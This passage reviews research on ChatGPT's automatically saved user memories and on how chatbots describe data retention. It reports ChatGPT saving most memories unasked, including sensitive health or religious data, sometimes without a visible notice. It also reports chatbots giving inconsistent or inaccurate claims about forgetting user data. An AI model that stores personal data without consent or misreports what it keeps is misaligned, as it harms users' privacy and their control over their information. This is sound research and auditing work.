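For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT users to request their own data under European privacy law and donate it. These data can show what the service remembers about real people, which audits with invented users can't. The 80 participants, mostly from Europe and the United States, had used ChatGPT regularly for at least 90 days. The files contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the participants.

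The researchers searched the message just before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". They found a request in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked.

A keyword search would miss a request such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", and it would wrongly count "how do I save this file?" as one. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, the September 2026 study of health privacy, got nearly the same result with a different sample and a more flexible search. It examined 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and looked for requests in several languages, allowing for spelling mistakes. It classified 95.4% of the memories as automatic.

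Dash and colleagues compared their findings with OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI described saved memories as details that users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but added that ChatGPT might also save useful information without a request. Automatic saving was therefore within the policy, but OpenAI emphasized users' control even though users had requested very few of the memories. If ChatGPT told someone "I only remember what you ask me to," it would be wrong about roughly 19 memories out of 20.

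The findings conflicted more directly with OpenAI's statement that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively. The researchers found that 7% of the memories, or about 144, contained data in the special categories that European law protects most strictly, such as health and religion. Even if all 84 requests had concerned such data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 of these memories without a request. This number is uncertain because the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the memories, and it agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time on a sample.

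The health study also found sensitive entries, although its headline figure is hard to interpret. It reports health disclosures in 41% of memories, mostly details such as age or occupation. But the same model gave 82% of the memories its lowest risk score, meant for memories with no personal health data, so by that measure at most 18% contained such data.

Users may not notice when ChatGPT saves something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports tests in which the "memory updated" notice did not always appear. Both studies cover the older, itemised saved memories. The newer data exports don't seem to include individual memories, so researchers can no longer easily repeat this work.

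A chatbot can also accurately report a memory that is wrong. One user in Dash and colleagues' sample asked ChatGPT for bands like Nirvana, and it saved that the user liked Nirvana. That was a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend. The researchers' automated judge classified 77% of the memories as stating or paraphrasing what users had written, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that the judge had no access to.

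### Testing what chatbots say about retention

None of these studies scores chatbots' answers about what the companies behind them keep. The closest attempt is *Data retention and AI chatbots* (2025) by Surfshark, which sells privacy software. Its researchers held six conversations with each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity, mentioned personal details, and ended by asking, "Can you forget everything you know about me?"

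Most of the chatbots said that they forgot information automatically or didn't collect personal details, or referred the researchers to a privacy policy. Meta AI referred them to the policy in five of its six conversations. Some of the others contradicted themselves, saying in one conversation that the user's data could be deleted and in another that there wasn't any. Surfshark compared these replies with the companies' privacy policies, which typically said that the companies collected and stored conversations.

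Surfshark's findings are good evidence that chatbots give inconsistent answers about retention, but they don't provide an error rate. Surfshark reports a count only for Meta AI and doesn't separate claims about the model's memory from claims about the company's records.

*Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT and Replika whether they would delete a user's chats after the user died. The researchers gave each account a false name, an age and a mock credit card number, then asked the question a day later. They used three accounts for each chatbot, which is enough to collect examples but too few to estimate how often the answers are wrong.

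A larger study could use questions that a company's published policy answers clearly, such as how long it normally keeps a chat after the user deletes it. Researchers could ask each question in 100 new chats, with web search on and off, and score the replies as correct, wrong, or a referral to the policy. They would also have to check that the company was still following its policy, since OpenAI's usual 30-day limit did not apply during the 2025 court order.
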